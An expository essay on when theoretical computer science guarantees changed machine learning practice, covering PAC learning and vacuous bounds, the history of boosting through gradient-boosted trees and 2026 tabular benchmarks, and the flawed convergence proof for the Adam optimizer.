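# When Theoretical Computer Science Guarantees Changed Machine Learning Practice

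## What a theoretical guarantee promises, and how it can change practice

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of which problems computers can solve and how much time, memory or data the solutions need. Machine learning is the practice of getting a program to do a task by fitting it to examples instead of writing out the rules. Since the 1980s, theorists have proved many theorems about machine learning. Some set an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data, or on how much can be learned from it about a person in its training set. Others set a minimum on how far someone must alter an input to change the model's answer. Such a theorem is a guarantee that, if certain assumptions hold, a stated quantity stays within a stated limit, either always or with a stated probability.

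People seldom dispute whether such proofs are correct, but it is harder to tell which of them changed what practitioners did.

### The parts of a guarantee

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) imagined drawing marbles at random from an urn that holds a great many marbles of S different kinds. He proved that about 200 × (S + 4.6) draws are enough to make it more than 99% likely that the kinds still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten kinds, that is roughly 2,900 draws.

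The example has all the parts of a guarantee. Its assumptions are that the urn holds at most ten kinds and that the draws are random and independent. The bounded quantity is the share of the urn belonging to unseen kinds. The failure probability of 1% allows for an unlucky run of draws. The range is every possible mix of the kinds, including mixes in which some are very rare.

Theorems vary widely in how many cases they cover. Valiant's covers every distribution. A theorem in cryptography typically covers every adversary within a threat model, which is a description of what the adversary can see and do. Other proofs cover a single case, such as a proof that no sufficiently small edit to one photograph will change one model's answer. Broad guarantees are often loose in ordinary cases because they must also hold in the worst case.

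A correct theorem can fail to help its user at any of these points. If somebody refills the urn from another source after the draws, the arithmetic is still right, but it doesn't apply to the new marbles. The theorem also doesn't help a user who cares about one particular rare marble, since it limits only the total share of what is missing.

### Valiant's model of learning

Valiant used this reasoning to define what it means to learn. Suppose a program must learn to tell pictures of dogs from other pictures. It receives labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis, which is a rule that labels any picture. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) distinguishes two measures of a hypothesis's error. Its empirical risk is its average error on the examples in hand, and its risk is its expected error on new data from a given source. The user cares about the risk, but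 the learner can compute only the empirical risk. The i.i.d. assumption connects the two by supposing that training examples and future cases come independently from one fixed distribution.

Researchers now call the model "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern definition. Fix a class of possible rules and assume that the true rule belongs to it. A PAC learner must succeed for every rule in the class, every distribution of examples, and every choice of two small numbers, the error limit ε and the failure probability δ. Success means that its hypothesis h satisfies

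Pr[ risk(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random draw of the training examples. (The ε in this formula is an error rate, and has nothing to do with the epsilon of differential privacy.) Both numbers are necessary. Some cases are so rare that a sample of reasonable size may never include them, so the learner needs an allowance for error. The sample may also be unrepresentative through bad luck, so it needs an allowance for outright failure.

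Valiant also required the learner to run in a feasible amount of time. Vladimir Vapnik had already developed a statistical theory of learning; according to Servedio, what was new was giving computation and statistics equal weight. In the original 1984 version, the learner saw only positive examples, could query an oracle, and was not allowed any false positives. Later versions also don't require the true rule to belong to the class, only that the learner's risk be within ε of the risk of the best rule in the class.

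How many examples does a learner need? Take a class of N rules and a learner that returns any rule consistent with all m examples. A bad rule, with risk above ε, labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore survives all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N × e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving gives

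m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

Rules such as "red and metal and not round" can be built from 20 yes-or-no features. Each feature may be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. According to the formula, 532 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from.

The guarantee does not cover any distribution other than the one that produced the training examples. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Valiant accepted this limit openly. In his view, teacher and learner need to agree on nearly all natural inputs, and their behaviour on unnatural ones is irrelevant. The theorem therefore does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

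### When a bound is vacuous

Solving the same formula for ε gives the error limit for a fixed number of examples, ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m. Consider a small neural network with one million adjustable parameters, each stored in 32 bits. There are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks, so ln N is at most about 22 million. If the network fits 50,000 training examples perfectly, the formula gives an error limit of about 44,400%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

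This bound is vacuous. It is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. A bound well below 100% can be nearly as useless. When a model chooses between two equally common labels, a bound of 50% guarantees no better accuracy than a coin toss. The blog post *All Models of Learning have Flaws*, which tabulates the weaknesses of a dozen or so approaches to machine learning, says that the bounds of statistical learning theory are often loose, "sometimes to the point of vacuousness", and that real data are not i.i.d.

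A vacuous bound, such as an upper limit of 44,400%, is consistent with any level of performance on unseen data. A 2026 forum post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, observes that by the classical measures no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on such data. That conclusion also requires the bounds to be roughly tight, an assumption the post states. The bound is loose largely because the theorem covers not just data such as photographs and text but also pure noise, which a large network could only memorise.

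Any bound on risk has to compete with an easy alternative. Practitioners keep back a held-out set, which is labelled data used only to measure error, and count the mistakes on it. This method also relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but it doesn't depend on how many rules the learner could have chosen from.

### Three routes from theorem to practice

A theorem can be true and far from vacuous without affecting practice. Theorems that do affect practice do so in one of three ways.

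People can adopt a method because of what its guarantee promises. The clearest example is differential privacy, a 2006 definition that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) lists the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google among its users. Random noise makes a census table less accurate, so these users would have no reason to add it without a theorem showing that it protects privacy.

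In other cases people keep the method and ignore the proof. Vapnik's theory of how to balance a rule's fit to the data against the richness of the class it comes from led to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. In *Learning Theory*, a defence of the field, Huggins (2013) says that these machines proved very useful "independent of their theoretical properties" because they need little tuning and work quite well on most data sets. Huggins names AdaBoost, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, as the other great practical product of learning theory.

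The third route is an impossibility result that redirects research. Valiant's paper contained an early one, showing that if good ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an attacker without it cannot construct a program that imitates the cipher, even after seeing many inputs and outputs. The existence of good ciphers is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some computational problem has no fast solution. In Huggins's view, results like this spare researchers wasted effort, since they can either give up on a class of functions or loosen their definition of learning. In work on fairness, a case closer to everyday use, theorists proved that several natural statistical definitions of equal treatment between groups cannot all hold at once except in trivial situations. Chawla and colleagues credit limits of this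 kind with steering research towards achievable goals.

It is less clear how much impossibility results influence people outside research. Engineers kept training neural networks even though networks can represent functions that are provably hard to learn under those same assumptions. They had little reason to stop, because the hardness results concern the hardest functions in a class, such as those built from ciphers, and most data do not come from such functions.

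For all three routes, we can test a theorem's influence by asking what practice would look like if nobody had proved it. This test is hard to pass because theory often comes after practice. A theorem that explains a method already in use may be valuable, but it was not why people started using the method. Replying to a talk that had likened machine learning to alchemy, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

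Credit can be hard to assign even when the theory came first. In the comments under *All Models of Learning have Flaws*, one reader cited support vector machines and boosting as examples of theory's influence, since both first appeared at theoretical conferences. Another participant doubted the claim for support vector machines, because their two main ideas, kernels and large margins, already existed. The best available evidence is often how users react when they learn that a proof does not cover their case, since those who carry on as before were not relying on it.

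### Breiman's challenge, and the case for theory

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who later invented random forests, thought very little theory would pass such a test. The growing emphasis on mathematical theory he noticed while refereeing papers for NIPS, the leading neural-network conference, prompted him to publish an essay in 1995. He wrote that mathematical theory is not critical to the development of machine learning. As evidence, he cited statistics, where intense theoretical work had not affected day-to-day practice or even later theory. He suggested this was because complex data are difficult to model analytically. Theorems rely on a model, and if the model describes the data poorly, they need not apply to the data.

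Breiman gave two examples of useful theory. Norbert Wiener and others had worked out the spectral analysis of stationary time series, which breaks a fluctuating signal into its component frequencies. Their work entered statistics only after John Tukey's heuristic work on estimating the spectrum. Results in approximation theory had suggested the pi-method, a technique for estimating functions from noisy data. Breiman did not mean the list to be complete, but he thought a fuller one would still be very short. In both examples theory supplied an idea for a method, and neither involves users relying on a proved limit.

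Chawla and colleagues take the opposite view. In their report on a July 2020 workshop of more than 76 participants, most of them American theorists, they call the positive impact of theoretical computer science on modern machine learning "undeniable". As evidence, they cite two Kanellakis Awards, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for theory that has affected practice. Robert Schapire received one for boosting, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik received the other for support vector machines. In the report, they also argue for research funding and say openly that they aim to convince readers that the field is vital.

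The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both awards honour methods that people adopted for their performance, and Breiman had allowed that theory sometimes suggests a good method. Differential privacy is much stronger evidence against him, because people use it for the guarantee its theorem provides, but it appeared eleven years after his essay. On large neural networks, the theorists concede his point. The report says classical theory cannot explain why such complex prediction rules work so well, a puzzle Breiman had listed in 1995. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, says the theory of deep learning has come to be motivated by the question of why deep networks do not overfit (memorise their training data and fail on new data).

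Work published in 2026 has not closed the gap between theory and practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mature theory could replace today's trial and error in model design with more reliable principles. *Position* (2026), a paper on what machine learning research should value, notes that theorists often study stylised models far from the most advanced systems. It recommends treating theory as partial and idealised while experiments proceed independently of it. Breiman would have had few objections to that. The stronger evidence against him comes from particular theorems. The oldest of the major cases is boosting, which Servedio calls a highly influential export from learning theory to applied machine learning.

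## Boosting: from a question about weak learners to gradient-boosted trees

Boosting combines many prediction rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate rule. It began as the answer to a theoretical question from the late 1980s. Gradient-boosted trees, which developed from boosting, became the usual choice for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or patient records).

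### Kearns and Valiant's question

A learner in the PAC model, also called a strong learner, must reach any error limit the user sets, however small. In 1988 and 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered weak learners, which only have to do slightly better than a coin toss between two labels. A weak learner must produce a rule whose error is at most 1/2 − γ, where the edge γ is a small positive number. (In the formal definition, the edge may shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial in the problem's size.) Like a strong learner, it must succeed for every distribution of examples. Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class of rules that has a weak learner also has a strong one.

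There were reasons to doubt that every weak learner could be turned into a strong one. The obvious approach is to run the weak learner many times and take a majority vote, but Kearns had argued convincingly that this fails. Kearns and Valiant had also found a class of functions that is weakly but not strongly learnable when the examples always come from the uniform distribution. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that the conversion is nevertheless possible if the weak learner works on every distribution. His proof is a procedure that runs the weak learner, whose rules have error a, on specially built distributions.

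1. Run the learner on the original examples to get a rule h1.
2. Build a source of examples on which h1 is right half the time. Toss a coin for each example. On heads, draw until h1 gets one right, and on tails, draw until h1 gets one wrong. Run the learner on this source to get h2. Since h1 is no better than a coin toss here, h2 must contain something new.
3. Keep only examples on which h1 and h2 disagree, and run the learner on those to get h3.
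4. Label new cases by a majority vote of the three rules.

The vote's error is at most 3a² − 2a³, which is below a for any a between 0 and 1/2. Let p be the share of cases that h1 and h2 both get wrong, and q the share that only h2 gets wrong. Half the examples in step 2 come from h1's mistakes and half from its successes, so h2's error there is p/(2a) + q/(2(1 − a)), and this equals a. The vote fails if h1 and h2 are both wrong, or if they disagree and h3 is wrong, so its error is p + a(q + a − p). Combining this with the equation for h2's error gives 3a² − 2a³. Filtering the examples therefore gives the vote the same error bound it would have if the three rules erred independently.

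One application of the procedure reduces a 40% error to 35.2%. The three-way vote is itself a learner, so the procedure can then combine three such votes. The next five levels reduce the error to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%.

This was not practical. Six levels need up to 3^6 = 729 weak rules. The filtering also wastes data, since finding one mistake by a rule that errs on 1% of cases takes about 100 draws. And the user must know the edge in advance, which is very hard to determine. Yoav Freund's 1990 algorithm was much more efficient but had the same requirement.

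Schapire suggested that the construction might turn a mediocre learning algorithm into a very good one, but most of the consequences he drew were theoretical. For example, if no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then on some distribution none can do even slightly better than guessing.

### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, in 1995. It grew out of a different problem. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, first ask how to divide resources among several options, round by round, with little regret (extra loss compared with the best single option in hindsight). Their method multiplies each option's weight up or down according to how it has just performed. AdaBoost does something similar to the training examples:

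1. Give each of the m training examples the weight 1/m.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule. Its error r is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − r)/r), so that more accurate rules count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α, and of each it got right by e^(−α). Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

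After T rounds, the final classifier is the weighted majority vote of the T rules.

If the first rule gets three of ten examples wrong, its error is 0.30 and its vote is 0.42. After step 4, the three misclassified examples have a weight of 1/6 each and the other seven have 1/14 each, so the three together hold exactly half the weight. The first rule would now do no better than chance. Schapire's original construction achieves the same effect by discarding examples, whereas AdaBoost keeps them all and changes their weights. In a worked example in Schapire's lecture slides *Boosting*, the next two rules have errors of 0.21 and 0.14 and receive votes of 0.65 and 0.92, so any two of the three rules can outvote the third.

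The guarantee concerns the training error, or empirical risk. If every rule has an edge of at least γ on the weighted examples it was trained on, then after T rounds

training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

The proof uses f(x), the weighted sum of votes on an example x, and y, the correct label of x, which is +1 or −1. When the vote is wrong, y·f(x) is zero or negative, so exp(−y·f(x)) is at least 1. The average of exp(−y·f(x)) over the training set is therefore at least the training error. That average also equals the product of the rescaling factors from step 4, and each factor is at most √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²).

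With an edge of 0.1, each rule is right on 60% of the weight, and the bound is exp(−0.02T). With 1,000 training examples, a training error below 1/1,000 must be zero. The bound falls below 1/1,000 when T > ln(1,000)/0.02 ≈ 345.4, so 346 rounds guarantee no training errors. Halving the edge to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed, to 1,382. AdaBoost doesn't use γ, because it measures each rule's error as it runs. If some rules have larger edges, the training error falls faster.

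The assumption of a constant edge is stronger than it looks. In *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, Schapire (2002) uses von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory to show that if, for every weighting of the examples, some rule has an edge of γ, then some weighted vote of the rules classifies every example correctly. But if two patients have identical records and only one of them is ill, a weighting that puts half the weight on each leaves every rule wrong about exactly one of them, so no rule has an edge. Real data often contain such pairs, and the result then doesn't guarantee a training error of zero.

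### The dispute over margins

The risk can be high even when the training error is zero. Freund and Schapire also bounded the risk by the training error plus a term of order √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds and d measures how rich the class of weak rules is. This term grows with T, which suggests that boosting for too many rounds leads to overfitting.

Schapire shows this happening on a small heart-disease data set with decision stumps, which are rules that test a single feature. But in early experiments the opposite often happened. On a standard data set for recognising letters, AdaBoost combined decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the features. By round 5, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. The test error fell to 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000, by which time the combined classifier had more than two million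 nodes.

Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee proposed an explanation in 1998. Training error measures only whether the vote was right, not by how much. They defined an example's margin as the weighted share of votes for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one, which ranges from −1 to 1. They proved that, for any threshold θ above zero, the risk is with high probability at most the share of training examples with margins of θ or less, plus a term of order √(d/(mθ²)). This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. In the letter experiment, boosting kept increasing the margins after training error reached zero. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had margins of at most 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

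Leo Breiman, whose 1995 essay had dismissed most theory, tested this explanation. Zhou's lecture on the dispute, *Boosting 25 Years*, describes how Breiman designed arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that directly maximises the smallest margin in the training set. Breiman had also proved a bound based on that smallest margin, which was tighter than the 1998 bound. If the explanation was right, arc-gv should have beaten AdaBoost. Arc-gv produced larger minimum margins, but its test error was higher in almost every case.

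Seven years later, Lev Reyzin and Schapire found a flaw in Breiman's experiment. He had tried to hold the trees' complexity constant by fixing their number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were generally deeper. When Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison with decision stumps, which all have the same depth, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but its margins were smaller overall. They concluded that the average or median margin matters more than the minimum.

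Zhou points out that this did not settle the question, because Breiman's bound was still tighter than the one it challenged. In 2013 Wei Gao and Zhou proved an even tighter bound that depends on the whole distribution of margins, including how much they vary. The margin account therefore still holds as a qualitative explanation, though repairing it took fifteen years. Schapire had already called the original bounds "rather weak" as quantitative predictions. People using AdaBoost did not have to wait for the outcome, because they could measure its error on a held-out set.

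### Mislabelled examples

Schapire lists a particular susceptibility to random label noise among AdaBoost's known drawbacks. The problem arises because AdaBoost gives more weight to examples that its rules misclassify. If an example is mislabelled, good rules keep "misclassifying" it, so its weight keeps growing and later rules concentrate on the error.

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio turned this observation into an impossibility theorem in 2008. It applies to a broad family of boosting algorithms that, like AdaBoost, add one rule at a time to reduce a convex penalty on the margins. For any such algorithm and any noise rate above zero, there is a simple data set that the algorithm learns perfectly when the labels are clean. If each label flips at random with that probability, the algorithm does no better than random guessing, even if it is stopped early. Some boosting algorithms outside this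 family provably tolerate such noise.

But Long and Servedio designed their data sets to make the algorithm fail, using a handful of distinct points and very simple weak rules. The theorem shows that no algorithm in the family can have a general guarantee against label noise, but not how much a few wrong labels will reduce accuracy on a typical data set. People kept using these algorithms, and the family includes close relatives of the methods that later became most popular.

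### From AdaBoost to XGBoost

The step from AdaBoost to those later methods came from statistics. In 2000, Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost can be read as fitting a familiar kind of model. Each round adds a term to the sum f(x), chosen to reduce the total of exp(−y·f(x)) over the training set. This total behaves much like the loss function (the measure of misfit) in logistic regression, the standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. On this reading, f(x) gives both a label and an estimated probability that y is +1, which is e^f(x)/(e^f(x) + e^(−f(x))).

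The statistical view also suggested replacing the exponential loss with the logistic one. AdaBoost gives an example on which the vote is badly wrong, with y·f(x) = −5, about 148 times the weight of one on which the vote is undecided, with y·f(x) = 0. With a logistic loss the ratio is only about 2, so one wrong label should do less damage. But Zhou cites experiments by David Mease and Abraham Wyner (2008) in which AdaBoost did better on noisy data than the logistic version, and larger trees did not cause the overfitting that the statistical view predicted. Zhou's main objection is that the statistical view never explained why AdaBoost resists overfitting.

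Several researchers, including Breiman and Friedman, noticed that AdaBoost performs a kind of gradient descent. In each round it finds the direction in which changing its predictions would reduce the loss fastest, and adds a rule that changes them in roughly that direction. This observation was very useful for designing new algorithms, because the same procedure can be used with other losses, including ones for predicting numbers, where "slightly better than a coin toss" has no obvious meaning.

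Gradient boosting is easiest to follow for squared error. Suppose a model currently predicts £300,000 for a house that sold for £340,000, leaving a residual of £40,000. The algorithm computes the residual for every house in the training set and fits a small decision tree to the residuals. If the tree puts this house in a group whose average residual is £30,000, the algorithm adds a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, to each prediction in the group. This house's prediction becomes £303,000. The algorithm then computes new residuals and fits another tree, often repeating this hundreds of times.

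XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin described in 2016, made gradient boosting fast and robust on large data sets. It penalises trees for having many leaves or extreme predictions, uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and handles missing values automatically. Chen and Guestrin reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost. LightGBM and CatBoost, two similar packages, followed within two years.

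### Whether users rely on a theorem

People adopted boosted trees for their performance. AdaBoost's bound limits the training error, which users can measure directly by counting mistakes. Users don't check the bound's assumption about the edge, and they couldn't satisfy it if the data contained contradictory examples. They choose the number of rounds by testing different settings on held-out data rather than by using the bound. The link between theory and practice is even weaker for gradient boosting, which often minimises losses that the original theorem does not cover.

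In *TabArena*, a benchmark of methods for tabular data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) share their impression that the most common reason practitioners prefer boosted trees to neural networks is that the boosted-tree software is better written and maintained.

Theory did supply the idea of looking only for rules barely better than guessing, which Schapire describes as a "shift in mind set". That idea made possible Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 face detector, which combines weak rules that compare light and dark rectangles in an image. Hardly any of these rules would be useful alone, and without the theorem few engineers would have thought them worth collecting. According to Zhou, the detector was about as accurate as the best of its time and 15 times faster.

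Statisticians would probably have arrived at boosted trees without AdaBoost, but some years later. They already had most of the parts. In the 1970s John Tukey had described smoothing a data set, smoothing the residuals and adding the two together. In 1981 Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published a regression method that adds terms one at a time, fitting each to what the earlier ones left unexplained. Breiman and Friedman had also helped to develop decision trees. But none of them had added up hundreds of trees in this way, and conventional wisdom held that so large a model would overfit. AdaBoost's surprising results drew Breiman and Friedman to the subject. That makes boosting a stronger case for theory than support vector machines, whose main ideas already existed.

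### Boosted trees in 2026

For years there was little doubt that boosted trees were the best method for tabular data. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, a blog post, describes them as having been "solidly on the throne". Their position is now much weaker.

To build TabArena, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The rest were duplicates, were too small, did not come from a real prediction task or had other faults. They then compared 16 methods, trying up to 200 random settings for each, and ranked them by Elo score, the system used to rank chess players. A method that leads another by 400 points is expected to win 10 times for every loss.

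With ordinary tuning, CatBoost came first. When several tuned versions of each method were combined, neural networks moved ahead on average, although LightGBM was still among the top three. Tabular foundation models did best on small data sets. These are neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

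In 2025 the leading foundation model for tabular data, TabPFNv2, could handle only 10,000 training rows. By September 2026 its successor could handle a million. Prior Labs' report on the successor, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), notes that the top ten on the TabArena benchmark now consists entirely of foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine many methods. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for foundation models on a separate benchmark of 189 classification tasks. It still recommends boosted trees for smaller data sets with many categorical features, and for two-label problems with more than about 44,000 rows.

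Both benchmarks include only data for which a random split into training and test sets is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 data sets. Some have temporal splits, in which the test cases come later than the training cases, as when a bank uses past records to block new fraud. Others have grouped splits, in which the test cases come from a hospital or country absent from the training data. The table lists the method with the best average rank in each of several overlapping categories of data.

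| Kind of data | Data sets | Best method in *Beyond IID* | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | Foundation model |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | Tuned neural network |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | Tuned neural network |
| 100 to 1,000 rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | Foundation model |
| 1,000 to 10,000 rows | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model |
| 10,000 to 100,000 rows | 30 | RealMLP | Tuned neural network |
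| Over 100,000 rows | 22 | RealMLP | Tuned neural network |
| A categorical feature with over 50 values | 30 | CatBoost | Boosted trees |

The paper's abstract states that traditional tree-based and deep learning models still dominate on grouped or large data. That is true of the two types together, but the top method on such data is a neural network. Boosted trees rank first only on data where some feature has many categories, such as a postcode or a product code. Even there, size explains much of the foundation models' weakness, since 43% of those data sets have more than 100,000 rows. When Purucker and colleagues controlled for the other properties, only large size and grouped splits significantly worsened the foundation models' rank. The result for grouped data is less certain, because it rests on 18 data sets, on which only about 5% of the differences between pairs of methods were statistically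 significant.

TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later and took first place overall on BeyondArena. Prior Labs says it still trails on grouped, temporal and large datasets. Tuned neural networks lead on all three, which suggests that boosted trees no longer lead in any of the benchmark's main categories. Prior Labs researchers helped build both TabArena and BeyondArena, but both include results unfavourable to the company.

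Boosted trees still have practical advantages. In the tests by Purucker and colleagues, CatBoost with default settings took 0.17 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, while the two best foundation models took about 2.4 seconds. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are free for commercial use, whereas the public licence for TabPFN-3.5's weights forbids production use. The case for keeping boosted trees and the case for replacing them are both empirical. The new models have no guarantee like the boosting theorem, but that doesn't affect any of these comparisons.

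## Adaptive optimizers: AdaGrad, Adam and a proof that was wrong

A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, and training changes all of them slightly, many thousands of times, whereas boosting adds new rules to a model and leaves the old ones unchanged. At each step the training program computes a gradient, the slope of the loss for each parameter, on a small batch of examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. The best-known optimizer, Adam, came out in 2014 with a theorem about its convergence. In 2018 three researchers at Google showed that the theorem is false, but most people went on using Adam.

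### Regret in online convex optimization

The theory behind these optimizers treats training as a repeated game. In round t the learner picks a point xₜ, which stands for the model's parameters, from an allowed set. Only then does it see the loss function fₜ, and it suffers the loss fₜ(xₜ). In training, fₜ would be the loss on the t-th batch. After T rounds the learner's regret is

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

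or its total loss minus that of the best single point in hindsight. (AdaBoost grew out of a problem of this kind.) The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero.

The theory lets an adversary choose the loss functions, so it needs no i.i.d. assumption. It assumes that the gradients and the allowed set are bounded and that every loss function is convex. A convex function's value at the midpoint between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, so a learner moving downhill can't get stuck in a local dip. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich proved that plain gradient descent, with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, has regret of order √T.

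### AdaGrad: step sizes from a regret bound

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all parameters, which works poorly on text data because most words are rare and the rare ones are often informative. In *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) derived a separate step size for each parameter from the regret bound.

Suppose the optimizer divides the gradient of parameter i by a scale sᵢ. One term of the regret bound is then proportional to

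Σᵢ Aᵢ/sᵢ

where Aᵢ is the sum of the squared gradients of parameter i over all rounds. Larger scales reduce this term but increase another, so Duchi and colleagues fixed the total of the scales and asked how best to divide it. At the optimum, a little extra scale must be worth the same to every parameter. The benefit of extra scale is Aᵢ/sᵢ², so this ratio must be equal for all parameters, which makes sᵢ proportional to √Aᵢ.

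The ideal scales depend on gradients that the learner hasn't seen yet. AdaGrad uses the gradients so far, which at most doubles this term of the bound. For each parameter x, with gradient gₜ in round t and overall step size η, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ / √(g₁² + … + gₜ²)

Suppose a common word's gradient is 1 in every round, while a rare word's gradient is 1 in only four rounds, the last of which is round 10,000. In that round, AdaGrad moves the common word's parameter by η/100 and the rare word's by η/2. Gradient descent with step size η/√t would move both by η/100.

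If word frequencies fall off steeply enough, AdaGrad's regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while gradient descent's grows with the square root. For a million parameters, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 14 and 1,000.

The square root in AdaGrad's update came from theory. Duchi and colleagues describe it as "a consequence of our formal analysis". A designer could easily have left it out, and AROW, a similar algorithm from 2009, scales its updates without one.

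### What Adam changed

AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never shrinks, so its steps keep getting smaller. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) notes that this hurts performance when losses are non-convex and most gradients are non-zero, as in neural networks. RMSProp, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented in a 2012 online course, replaced the sum with a moving average that gives older gradients less weight.

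Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the two ideas and also averaged the gradient itself:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η mₜ/√vₜ

Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. With the default β₂ of 0.999, a gradient's weight in vₜ halves about every 693 rounds. Multiplying every gradient by 100 barely changes the steps, which makes η easy to set.

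Kingma and Ba's theorem gives Adam a regret of order √T, so its average regret goes to zero. The theorem assumes convex losses, bounded gradients and iterates that stay within a bounded distance of each other. It also requires η to shrink as 1/√t and β₁ to decay towards zero, though people usually keep β₁ fixed. Kingma and Ba wrote that their analysis does not apply to non-convex problems and offered experiments for those instead.

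Other researchers accepted the theorem as proven. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016), a theoretical paper on neural networks, restates it under the heading "Adam has no-regret".

### A counterexample with one parameter

Reddi and colleagues refuted the theorem with a counterexample that has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx in every third round, with C above 2, and −x in the other two. With C = 3, the total loss over three rounds is 3x − x − x = x, so the best fixed choice is −1 and the worst is +1.

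With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, vₜ jumps to about 8.2 when the slope is 3, so Adam divides the gradient by 2.86 and moves x only 1.05η to the left. In the next two rounds, vₜ falls to 1.72 and then 1.07. Adam now divides by much less, so the two small gradients together move x further right than the large one moved it left. The table gives the moves as multiples of η once the averages have settled. Its last column is for AMSGrad, the repaired method described below.

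| Round | Slope | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −1 | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Net move | | −1.00 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

With η fixed at 0.1, Adam starts at 0 and reaches +1, the worst point, in about 15 cycles. From then on it loses at least 2 more per cycle than a learner that stays at −1, so its average regret settles at no less than 2/3 instead of the zero guaranteed by the theorem. Shrinking η as the theorem requires doesn't help.

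The original proof fails because it assumes that the effective step size, η/√vₜ, never grows. This holds for AdaGrad, whose sum of squared gradients can only increase, but Adam's moving average can fall after a large gradient, which makes the effective step grow.

People don't normally train with a β₂ of 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a counterexample exists for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual defaults. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the worst point. Practitioners had already seen something similar in real training, where Adam-like methods converged poorly when only a few batches gave large, informative gradients.

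Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the result to every fixed β₁ and β₂, using the same three-round cycle with a large slope just above 2. They note that the language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with settings that the 2018 theorem already covered. But the regret in their example can be very small. At GPT-3's settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, their formulas work only for a large slope below about 2.003, which gives an average regret of less than 0.002 per round.

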